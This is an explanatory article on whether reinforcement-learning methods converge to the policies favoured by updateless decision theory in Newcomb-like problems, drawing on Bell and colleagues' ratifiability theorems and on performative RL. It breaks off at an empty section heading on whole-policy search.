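# Can reinforcement learning find updateless policies?

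## Updateless choice and reinforcement learning

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should follow whichever policy would have been best to adopt before it observed anything. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earned more of it. UDT is meant for situations in which a predictor can anticipate what the agent will do and react to the prediction. The standard mathematics of RL assumes that there is no such predictor. It is therefore unclear whether an RL program that meets one would learn the policy that UDT favours or move steadily away from it.

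### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of choice under prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

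Under causal decision theory (CDT), as formulated in Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, an agent should do what causes good results, even if the act is also a symptom of bad results that it does not cause. The agent lists the hypotheses about how the outcome might depend on its act, then ranks acts by their average value across these hypotheses, weighted by probability. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the choice does not affect which is true. If m is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is, so a follower of CDT two-boxes.

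Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect given that it performs them, so the act counts as evidence about what is in the box. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing has $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. An agent that follows EDT therefore one-boxes if r exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

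### When the agent has already looked

EDT loses this advantage once the agent can see what the predictor did. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent looks into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor has filled the second box only if it expected the agent to leave the smaller sum behind on seeing the second box full. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so under both CDT and EDT it should take both boxes.

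Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends that answer on the grounds that taking both boxes guarantees more than taking one. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves rich, while most of those who take both leave with the small sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom he is criticising, think this is what makes one-boxing rational, since they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who have it. An RL researcher can mostly stay out of that dispute, because one policy earns more reward than the other whichever choice is rational, and the researcher can ask whether a learning method finds it.

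Counterfactual mugging extends the same idea. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a sum of money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all of this and knows that the coin has landed tails, so paying now gains it nothing in the world it is in.

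Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that before the toss, followers of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent's earlier self would restrict its later self's choices if it could. An AI with such preferences has a reason to rewrite its own decision procedure before the coin lands.

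### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) proposed a procedure that needs no rewriting. An AI's decision algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or a list of candidate programs, which may run S in several places, including where the agent acts and where a predictor works out what the agent would do. For each possible Y, S estimates how all those programs would run if it returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

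This procedure never deletes the worlds that the input has ruled out. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. S's answer to the request for money appears in both branches. In one, the agent hands over the money. In the other, a prediction routine computes how S would answer the same request, and the result determines what the agent receives. Both branches keep their weight of one half, so paying is the better choice if the predictor is accurate enough.

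Updateless choice still reproduces ordinary learning from evidence where that learning is useful. If a world-program never runs S on input X and does not otherwise depend on S's answer, it contributes the same amount to every option and so does not affect the comparison. Dai uses the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The rule that best predicts each draw gives the fraction of red balls still in the urn, which is also what a Bayesian who updates after every draw would report.

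This first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best output for the one input that has arrived. Dai had assumed that such choices would produce the best overall strategy, but he then found an apparent counterexample, which led to his February 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In this example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must answer A or B, and each earns $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Each copy considers only its own answer, and the procedure treats A and B the same, so nothing makes the copies choose different answers.

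UDT 1.1 fixes this by choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings in the example earn the money. With any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, both copies choose the same winning mapping, and each gives the output that mapping assigns to its own input.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares the two versions. Here, E is a complete history of how the world-programs run, U(E) is its utility, and M is the agent's estimate of that history's probability given what the algorithm does.

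- UDT 1.0, on receiving X, returns the output Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E.
- UDT 1.1 finds the mapping f that maximises Σ M(f, E) · U(E), and on receiving X returns f(X).

The second formula uses the input only to look up the answer, not to carry out the maximisation. From here on, "UDT" without a number means UDT 1.1.

The post *UDT1.01*, which opens a series on turning the theory into a workable algorithm, explains the repair in terms of games. It treats the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player, with all players trying to maximize the same total payoff. Each player can be doing the best it can given what the others do while the team as a whole does badly. Choosing the whole mapping from situations to actions at once rules this out.

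Comparing every mapping takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a three-step problem has seven decision points and 128 deterministic mappings. A ten-step problem has 1,023 decision points and 2^1,023 mappings. The formula also assumes that the agent knows how every predictor would respond to every mapping, but doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from. *UDT1.01* attributes a decade of slow progress largely to this gap. RL instead starts with a program that has no knowledge of its environment and must learn from its rewards alone.

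### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, the environment is in some state s and the RL agent takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game of chess. The agent aims for a large total reward, in which a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action for each observation, written π(a | s) when the agent sees the state. Apart from the probabilities, a policy is the same as the mapping in UDT 1.1.

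Much of RL works through action values. The action value q of taking a in s is the expected future reward of doing so while otherwise following the current policy. A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects the estimate it has just used. Under the rule known as Q-learning, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

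where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 10, the episode ends there and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6.

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another one is better, so learners have to explore. An ε-greedy learner takes the top action with probability 1 − ε and some other action the rest of the time. A softmax learner makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β is called the temperature. It chooses almost evenly when β is high and nearly always takes the top action when β is low. Designers commonly lower ε or β during training to reduce exploration over time.

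Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that seems to raise the reward. The classic version is REINFORCE, or the score-function gradient. The learner plays an episode and records its actions and the return G, which is the total reward that followed. For each recorded action, it then moves θ a small step along G · ∇ log π(a | s), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This raises the probability of the recorded actions in proportion to the return. Whole-policy search is a cruder method that tries out complete policies and scores each by its return, without assigning values to individual actions.

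### Where the predictor fits

RL theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The policy matters only through the actions it produces, so two agents that take the same action in the same state face the same probabilities, even if one always takes that action and the other takes it one time in a thousand. This is why an agent in an MDP can do well by finding the best action in each state separately, and why every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises. It is also why UDT rarely comes up in ordinary problems, where, according to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, choosing a whole policy in advance and updating before each choice lead to the same behaviour.

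Here, a predictor is any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy and not only on the actions it has taken. No part of a Markov decision process (MDP) depends on the policy in this way. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on how the agent was disposed to choose, so an agent that takes only that box by fluke finds a different amount in it than an agent that does so habitually.

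Many statements of Newcomb's problem are an exception. In them, the predictor guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary MDP can represent this version. Each action has its own fixed odds of a full box, so the average rewards equal the expected values that EDT uses, and Q-learning should learn to one-box without trouble. Bell and colleagues argue that another kind of predictor is more realistic when the agent is an AI, because a program can at least behave pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code can know the probabilities it draws from.

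For that case they define a Newcomblike decision process (NDP). An NDP has the same parts as an MDP (states, actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor), except that T and R also take the policy π as an argument. The next state comes from T(s, a, π) and the reward from R(s, a, s′, π). Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes. Unlike rational opponents in a game, the environment may respond to the policy in any way.

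Their everyday example is a self-driving car. When other drivers don't know how the car drives, careful driving may take a little longer but prevent many accidents. Once they learn that cars of this type always yield, some of them cut in, which makes the careful policy slower and reduces its safety benefit. These drivers are responding to the policy rather than to any single careful action.

All the problems described so far fit the model, though the policy enters at a different place in each:

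- In Newcomb's problem, the reward for an action depends on the probability of one-boxing.
- In the transparent version, the policy affects which state the agent finds itself in, since the chance of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing one.
- In counterfactual mugging, the reward after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails, a state that the agent does not visit in that episode.

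The quantity by which to judge a policy is its ex ante value, J(π), the expected total reward of following π, computed before any observation is made. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, J(π) is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … given that the agent follows π and that the environment responds to π. The expectation covers every coin toss, including those whose result the agent will later see. An updateless policy is a policy that maximises J, even where it prescribes an action that looks costly once an observation is in. It is what a UDT agent would choose if it knew the environment. (A UDT agent that did not know it would also have to average over its prior beliefs about which environment it was in.)

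### The payoffs in Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into an NDP with smaller sums. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. There is one state, and each episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, as if it had run a copy of the agent once and predicted that the agent would do the same.

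An agent that one-boxes gets 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, an expected reward of 10p. An agent that two-boxes gets 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which comes to 5 + 10p. The policy one-boxes with probability p and two-boxes with probability 1 − p, so its ex ante value is

J = p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Expected reward of one-boxing, 10p | Expected reward of two-boxing, 5 + 10p | Ex ante value, J = 5 + 5p |
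|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better than one-boxing by exactly 5 at every value of p in the table's range. Yet J rises with p and is highest at p = 1, where the agent always one-boxes.

The two comparisons are consistent because they hold different things fixed. Comparing the actions at a given p holds the predictor's behaviour fixed, so taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one. When two values of p are compared, the predictor's behaviour changes too. If the agent raises p by 0.1, it gives up the transparent box in an additional 10% of episodes and loses 0.5 on average. The predictor also fills the opaque box in an additional 10% of episodes, which gains the agent 1 on average because it always takes that box. The net gain is 0.5 for an increase of 0.1 in p, which matches J's slope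 of 5.

An agent with p = 1 would receive the reward of 15 in the last row if it somehow two-boxed once. No policy can earn that reward regularly, because a policy that regularly two-boxes has a lower p. A learner that compares actions will keep finding that two-boxing earns 5 more, while one that compares whole policies has a chance to detect how expected reward changes with p.

Researchers can determine whether a learning method ends up at p = 1, or more generally at the policy with the highest J in a given NDP, by proving a result about the algorithm or by running it and looking at the probabilities it arrives at. These methods test behaviour, but whether training produces an agent that reasons updatelessly depends on what goes on inside the agent. Such an agent compares whole policies by their ex ante value and would do the same in a problem it had never met. A lookup table whose only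 entry is "one-box" has the updateless policy for Newcomb's problem but does no reasoning. An agent that reasons exactly as UDT prescribes may still two-box if it wrongly believes that the predictor is guessing at random.

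## Why learners that value actions settle on two-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, a value-based learner keeps finding that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action that policy takes must look best while the agent is following it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this condition.

### Ratifiable policies

Ratificationism is the view that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that the agent has made that decision. The view depends on a distinction between deciding and acting, which philosophers usually draw using causal concepts. An NDP already contains this distinction, because the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act.

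Let q_π(a | s) be the value of action a in state s when the agent follows policy π and the environment responds to π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action with positive probability under π has the highest q_π of any action available there. The environment's response to π stays fixed across this comparison.

Ratifiable policies can perform poorly. In the Coordination Game, the agent and an opponent each choose a or b, and the opponent draws its choice from the same policy as the agent. Both receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is strongly ratifiable, because a is worth nothing against an opponent who always chooses b. Always choosing a is also strongly ratifiable and earns twice as much. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is strongly ratifiable too, because both actions are then worth 2/3.

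### Why the learner can converge to nothing else

The theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability that it takes an action whose estimated value is clearly below the highest estimate shrinks to zero. It also assumes that the learner's estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to some π*, its estimates converge to the true action values under π*. The proof is by contradiction.

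1. Suppose the policy converges to π*. Suppose also that, in a state the learner keeps visiting, π* takes action b with positive probability even though action a is worth d more under π*.
2. Because the estimates are accurate in the limit, each eventually comes within d/3 of its true value. From then on, a's estimate exceeds b's by at least d/3.
3. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking b then falls to zero.
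4. This contradicts the supposition that π* takes b with positive probability.

The argument depends mostly on the accuracy assumption. Bell and colleagues show that this assumption holds for Q-learning and two related update rules, SARSA and Expected SARSA, if the NDP is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in transition probabilities and rewards. The learner must also keep a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The theorem extends to neural networks whose estimates converge to the true values, but it does not establish whether a given network's estimates do so.

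In Newcomb's problem, any policy that one-boxes with positive probability p fails the test, because two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at that p. Only the policy with p = 0 passes, so it is the only one the learner can converge to. It is also the worst policy, since the ex ante value is 5 + 5p.

A softmax learner shifts gradually toward two-boxing as its temperature falls, and its reward falls too. Suppose its estimates are accurate for its current policy, so that its estimate for two-boxing is always 5 higher than its estimate for one-boxing. At a very high temperature it chooses almost evenly and earns about 7.5 per episode. At a temperature of 5 it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns about 6.3, and at a temperature of 1 it one-boxes less than 1% of the time and earns about 5.03.

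Counterfactual mugging gives the same result. Suppose the predictor asks the agent for 1 if a fair coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, pays the agent 10 with probability x, where x is the agent's probability of paying when asked. The ex ante value is ½ · 10x − ½ · x = 4.5x, which is highest when the agent always pays. But after tails, paying is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0 whatever x is, because the agent receives the 10 only in episodes where the coin landed heads. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to refuse.

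These learners end up two-boxing because they choose a policy but assign values to actions. Their choice is a policy because the predictor responds to the probabilities they settle on. In most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, the learner instead assigned values directly to whatever it chose. Bell and colleagues note that such learners usually end up choosing the option with the highest evidential expected utility. The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also generally choose what EDT recommends.

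This mismatch does no harm in an MDP, so the usual theory of RL doesn't reveal it. In an MDP, the optimal policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation, which equates the value of a state with the value of the best action in it. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy earns 10, but the best action under that policy is worth 15, so the equation fails.

### What happens when exploration stops

A learner that stops trying an action may never correct a bad estimate of it. Bell and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which requires accurate estimates only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often. Such a learner can converge only to a weakly ratifiable policy. Under such a policy, all the actions the learner takes in a given state are equally valuable, but actions it never takes may be better.

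Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one action in each state. A learner that explores too little can therefore settle on one-boxing. If it one-boxes early on, gets a reward of 10 each time and initially estimates the reward for two-boxing at less than 10, it may stop exploring before it learns that two-boxing would have given it 15. But two-boxing is also deterministic, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one policy rather than the other. Which one the learner reaches depends on its initial estimates and on chance.

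Some optimal policies fail even this weaker test. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the agent takes the first with probability p. The second action gives a reward of −100(p − ½)², and the first always gives 1 more. The ex ante value is p − 100(p − ½)², which reaches its maximum of about 0.5 at p = 0.505. This policy sometimes takes the second action even though the first is always better, so no learner covered by either theorem can converge to it. With enough exploration, the learner can converge only to p = 1, where the ex ante value is −24.

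### Ratifiable policies that learners cannot reach

Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also underlies a standard proof that games have equilibria. For each policy π, consider the set of policies that take only the best actions given π. This set is never empty, and any mixture of two policies in it is also in it. If the NDP is continuous, the set also varies with π regularly enough for Kakutani's theorem to apply, so some policy belongs to its own set and is therefore strongly ratifiable.

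Continuity is a reasonable assumption for many predictors. Even a predictor that has the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code several times, and its predictions then vary continuously with the policy. A predictor that responds only to the agent's most likely action is discontinuous, and there may then be no ratifiable policy.

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. The standard illustration is Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the agent. In the NDP version, the agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and nothing if it meets him, and Death is in each city with the same probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. If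 the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. The two are equal only at d = ½, which is both the only strongly ratifiable policy and the only optimal one, with an ex ante value of 5.

An ε-greedy learner cannot follow that policy, because it always gives one action probability 1 − ε and the other ε. If it keeps exploring while ε shrinks to zero, the theorem implies that its policy never converges. While the learner mostly chooses Damascus, Death is mostly there too, so its occasional trips to Aleppo usually avoid Death and raise its estimate for Aleppo. Eventually it switches to mostly choosing Aleppo, Death does the same, and its estimate for Damascus rises until it switches back.

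A softmax learner can also fail, even though it can mix evenly. Bell and colleagues showed this with a three-action NDP called the Repellor Problem. The expected reward of each action includes the probability of the next action in a cycle. As long as every action has a probability of at least ¼, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability. Even mixing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Close to it, however, an action that the learner takes slightly more often also earns slightly more, so its estimate rises and the learner takes it more often still. As the temperature falls, the learner reacts to ever smaller differences between estimates, so the imbalance grows faster. Bell and colleagues proved that the policy almost surely does not converge if the learner explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action.

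### Experiments with cooling and with losses

Bell and colleagues ran simulations to see how softmax learners behave in less contrived problems. One used Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of nothing. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, Damascus is worth 10a and Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is again both the only strongly ratifiable policy and the optimal one. The asymmetry makes the results easier to interpret. A softmax learner at high temperature mixes almost evenly whatever it has learned, and even mixing is no longer optimal in this version.

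The temperature on the nth iteration was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 iterations and counted as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. The expected estimate is 5 for a learner that always goes to Aleppo and 6.67 at the target policy. The threshold is a proxy, since a run could pass it without reaching exactly 2/3. Bell and colleagues did 20,000 runs at each multiple of 0.025 for α, and 510,000 at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

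Learners reliably reached the target when they cooled slowly enough. The success rate bent sharply at α = 0.5, and the purpose of the extra runs was to check that the bend was real. It possibly occurs because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, the learner may commit based on differences that are still mostly noise.

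The other experiment used loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which a win earns 1, a draw earns 0 and a loss earns −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. Playing each move with equal probability is the only strongly ratifiable policy, but it earns −3 on average. Always playing rock earns 0 because every game is a draw. However, it is not ratifiable, since paper would win every time against an opponent that always plays rock.

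Mixing evenly is also unstable here. Suppose the agent raises the probability of rock by 0.02 and lowers the other two by 0.01 each. Scissors becomes riskier, and its value falls from −3 to −3.21. Paper's value rises to −2.88, and rock's rises to −2.91 because paper is now rarer. The learner therefore shifts further towards rock and paper instead of returning to an even mixture.

Bell and colleagues conjecture that a slowly cooling softmax learner never converges in this game, but they have no proof. Their evidence is five runs with temperature 1/log t at time t. They make a stronger conjecture about ε-greedy learners, that even the long-run proportion of each move fails to converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, learners switched from move to move and stayed with each for longer and longer. One would expect this when each estimate is the average of all past rewards, since a longer history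 takes longer to outweigh. The runs fit both conjectures, but they are few and 1/log t cools slowly, so they don't rule out convergence much later.

### Long-run frequencies

A learner whose policy keeps changing may still take each action a stable proportion of the time in the long run. Bell and colleagues proved three conditions that these limiting frequencies must satisfy. The results cover one-state problems in which the learner, at each moment, takes the action it values most with probability close to 1, as an ε-greedy learner does when ε shrinks over time.

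- If the frequencies converge, all the actions taken with positive frequency must earn the same reward when the agent always takes them. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns nothing, so the two cannot both have positive frequency.
- If more than one action has positive frequency, then for each of them some alternative must look at least as good while the agent is almost always taking that action. Otherwise the learner could stay with it for ever.
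- Suppose that an action has zero frequency but the learner keeps trying it, mostly while following policies close to those it usually follows. Then the action must either look no better than the usual ones under at least one of those policies, or earn less than they do when the agent always takes it.

A learner can choose each action at the optimal long-run frequency and still get a low reward. For example, an ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus might spend exactly half its time in each city, as the optimal policy does. But Death responds to the learner's current probabilities, which strongly favour one city at any given moment. With ε = 0.01, the learner earns about 0.2 per episode, while a learner that chose each city with probability 0.5 in every episode would earn 5.

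In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the third condition allows two-boxing to have zero frequency, even though two-boxing looks better whenever the agent is mostly one-boxing.

For example, an ε-greedy learner might have ε = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1, and estimates of 9.9 for one-boxing and 9.8 for two-boxing. It one-boxes 99% of the time, so the opaque box is nearly always full. When it explores, two-boxing pays 15 and the estimate for two-boxing rises to 10.32. Two-boxing now has the higher estimate, so the predictor nearly always leaves the box empty. The next time the learner two-boxes, it gets 5, the estimate drops to 9.79, and it returns to one-boxing. As long as this cycle continues, it two-boxes in only about 2% of episodes and earns close to 10 on average.

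The theorem on strong ratifiability still holds, because this learner's policy never converges. The learner's success also depends on its initial estimates. If it starts with estimates of 5 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, the predictor nearly always leaves the box empty and exploratory one-boxing nearly always earns nothing, so the learner is unlikely to discover what consistent one-boxing would earn. A softmax learner whose policy changes slowly doesn't get the same accidental protection against two-boxing, because it tries both actions under nearly the same prediction and so keeps observing that two-boxing earns 5 more.

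### The connection with games

Many of these difficulties are familiar from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent, π is strongly ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow π. The three ratifiable policies of the Coordination Game are its three symmetric equilibria.

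Value-based learning also resembles fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s in which each player chooses the best response to the other players' past behaviour. If fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. It converges in two-player zero-sum games and in nearly all games with two players and two actions each, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can fail to converge in other games.

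But some predictors don't behave like players in a game. Bell and colleagues point out, for example, that human drivers probably don't reason rationally about rare events such as crashes, and that they have only a simplified picture of how a self-driving car behaves.

When several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that changes as the others learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the fixed point of each agent's value updates also moves, and that stored experience comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists. The learned values are averages over the other agents' changing behaviour, so they may not be correct for any single game. The ε-greedy learner in the Newcomb calculation has a similar problem. It estimates the value of two-boxing at about 10 by averaging rewards of 15 and 5, although two-boxing never gives a reward of 10.

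A better learning rule may not remove the problem. The same work cites a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell about uncoupled rules, under which players adjust their strategies without using the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule in the class they studied reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### The case for value-based learners

None of this makes value-based learning useless when predictors are present. In several of these problems the ratifiable policy is also the updateless one.

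| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Ex ante value | Highest possible ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coordination Game | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 0.67 | 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability 1/3 | −3 | 0 |

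Value-based learners can also do well in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. The best policy is to play each move with equal probability, and Bell and colleagues report that some value-based learners find it.

They also argue that most real environments depend only partly on the policy. Other drivers may react to a self-driving car's reputation, but most of what happens on the road depends on what the car does. To see why the degree of dependence matters, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the policy with probability k and otherwise fills the opaque box on the toss of a fair coin. Two-boxing is still worth 5 more at every p, but the ex ante value now changes by 10k − 5 as p goes from 0 to 1. If k is below ½, two-boxing is the best policy and the learner is right to converge to it. If k is above ½, the learner loses 10k − 5 by two-boxing,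 which reaches 5 when the predictor always reads the policy.

Whether value-based learners two-box also depends on how the predictor works. They should one-box if the predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* that unmodified RL algorithms reached the answer that maximises expected utility in their version of Newcomb's problem.

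Value-based methods have also been developed for decades, whereas general NDPs would require new algorithms. Bell and colleagues therefore think the most realistic approach is to extend value-based learning so that it detects and corrects the failures they describe. That seems sensible where policy-dependence is weak. In the full Newcomb problem, though, the correction would have to override an accurate comparison of the two actions, so it would need a separate estimate of how the environment responds to the policy.

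### Performative reinforcement learning

Separate research on prediction has drawn much the same distinction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) examined predictive models that change the data they are meant to predict. Developers often respond by retraining the model on new data. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that already best fits the data it produces.

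*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended this idea to policies. In its framework, deploying a policy π creates an MDP, M(π), with its own rewards and transition probabilities. A performatively stable policy is optimal within the MDP it creates. A performatively optimal policy has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the MDP that it creates, so it is updateless in the sense used here.

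"Performative Reinforcement Learning" mentions Bell and colleagues as a possible forerunner but treats the NDP setting as having no notion of equilibrium. Strong ratifiability is such a notion. If, in the environment M(π) that π creates, no action in any state is better than those π already takes, then π is optimal in M(π). A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is therefore also performatively stable.

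Mandal and colleagues use a one-state example to show how far the two solutions can differ. Action a earns ½ − εθ and action b earns ½ + εθ, where θ is the probability of choosing a and ε here is a small positive constant. Always choosing b is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time earns an average of ½ + ε/8 per step, because choosing a occasionally increases the reward from b.

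Their main result is that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner's objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Without the penalty, retraining in Newcomb's problem immediately turns a one-boxing agent into a two-boxing one. When the agent one-boxes, the box is full, and the best response to a full box is to take both. The box is then empty, and taking both is still the best response. With the penalty that the theorem requires, the learner would one-box about 49% of the time, mainly because the penalty outweighs the payoffs.

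Later studies relaxed the assumptions but mostly kept stability as the goal. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adjust slowly to a new policy, as drivers presumably would to a new type of car. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds the distance between the stable and optimal policies, which suggests that learners can do reasonably well when the environment is not very sensitive to the policy.

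Randomising over policies removes some obstacles to convergence. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that draws a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode and an environment that then responds to the policy drawn. He proves that a simple learning rule always produces a locally stable mixture, even if the environment responds discontinuously. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. Stability against every alternative policy is harder to achieve, and in one of his examples no mixture comes close to it.

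However, no mixture that includes one-boxing is stable. Suppose the policies in a mixture one-box with average probability p. The mixture earns 5 + 5p on average, while always two-boxing in the environments those policies create would earn 5 + 10p. The mixture is therefore unstable by 5p, which is zero only when p = 0. The definition evaluates the alternative policy with boxes filled for the policies actually deployed, which is the same comparison that misleads a value-based learner.

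Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, seek the optimal policy rather than a stable one. Their algorithm estimates how total reward changes when the learner deploys slightly different policies. It provably reaches the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly to policy changes and a term rewarding randomness is strong enough relative to that response. The method works because it measures the effect of the policy itself, which action values leave out.

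### Methods outside the theorems

The theorems of Bell and colleagues cover only simple value-based learners that have no model of their environment, and the results on limiting frequencies apply only to one-state problems. They don't establish how quickly learners converge, although their simulations suggest that convergence is slow even in very small problems. They also don't cover agents that cannot see the full state or that forget what they have seen. Forgetting matters here because an agent that cannot tell two occasions apart must use the same policy on both, much as an agent and a predictor's copy of it do.

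They did not study model-based methods, in which the agent plans using a model of the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a planning agent on Newcomb's problem, Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game. The agent chose the optimal policy in all three, but it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows what an agent can do with the right model but not how it would learn one.

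Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead predict expected reward as a function of the whole policy. In principle this would avoid the failures they describe, though they caution that nobody knows whether it is practical. They don't cover policy-gradient methods, which need not estimate action values.

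## Whether searching over whole policies is already updateless

If whole-policy search scores each policy by its average return over complete episodes, that score estimates the ex ante value J, which UDT 1.1 also uses to rank policies. On this view, some standard RL is updateless by construction, and value-based learners fail only because they assign values to single actions. Aryal and colleagues similarly take the theorems of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

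### The case for whole-policy search

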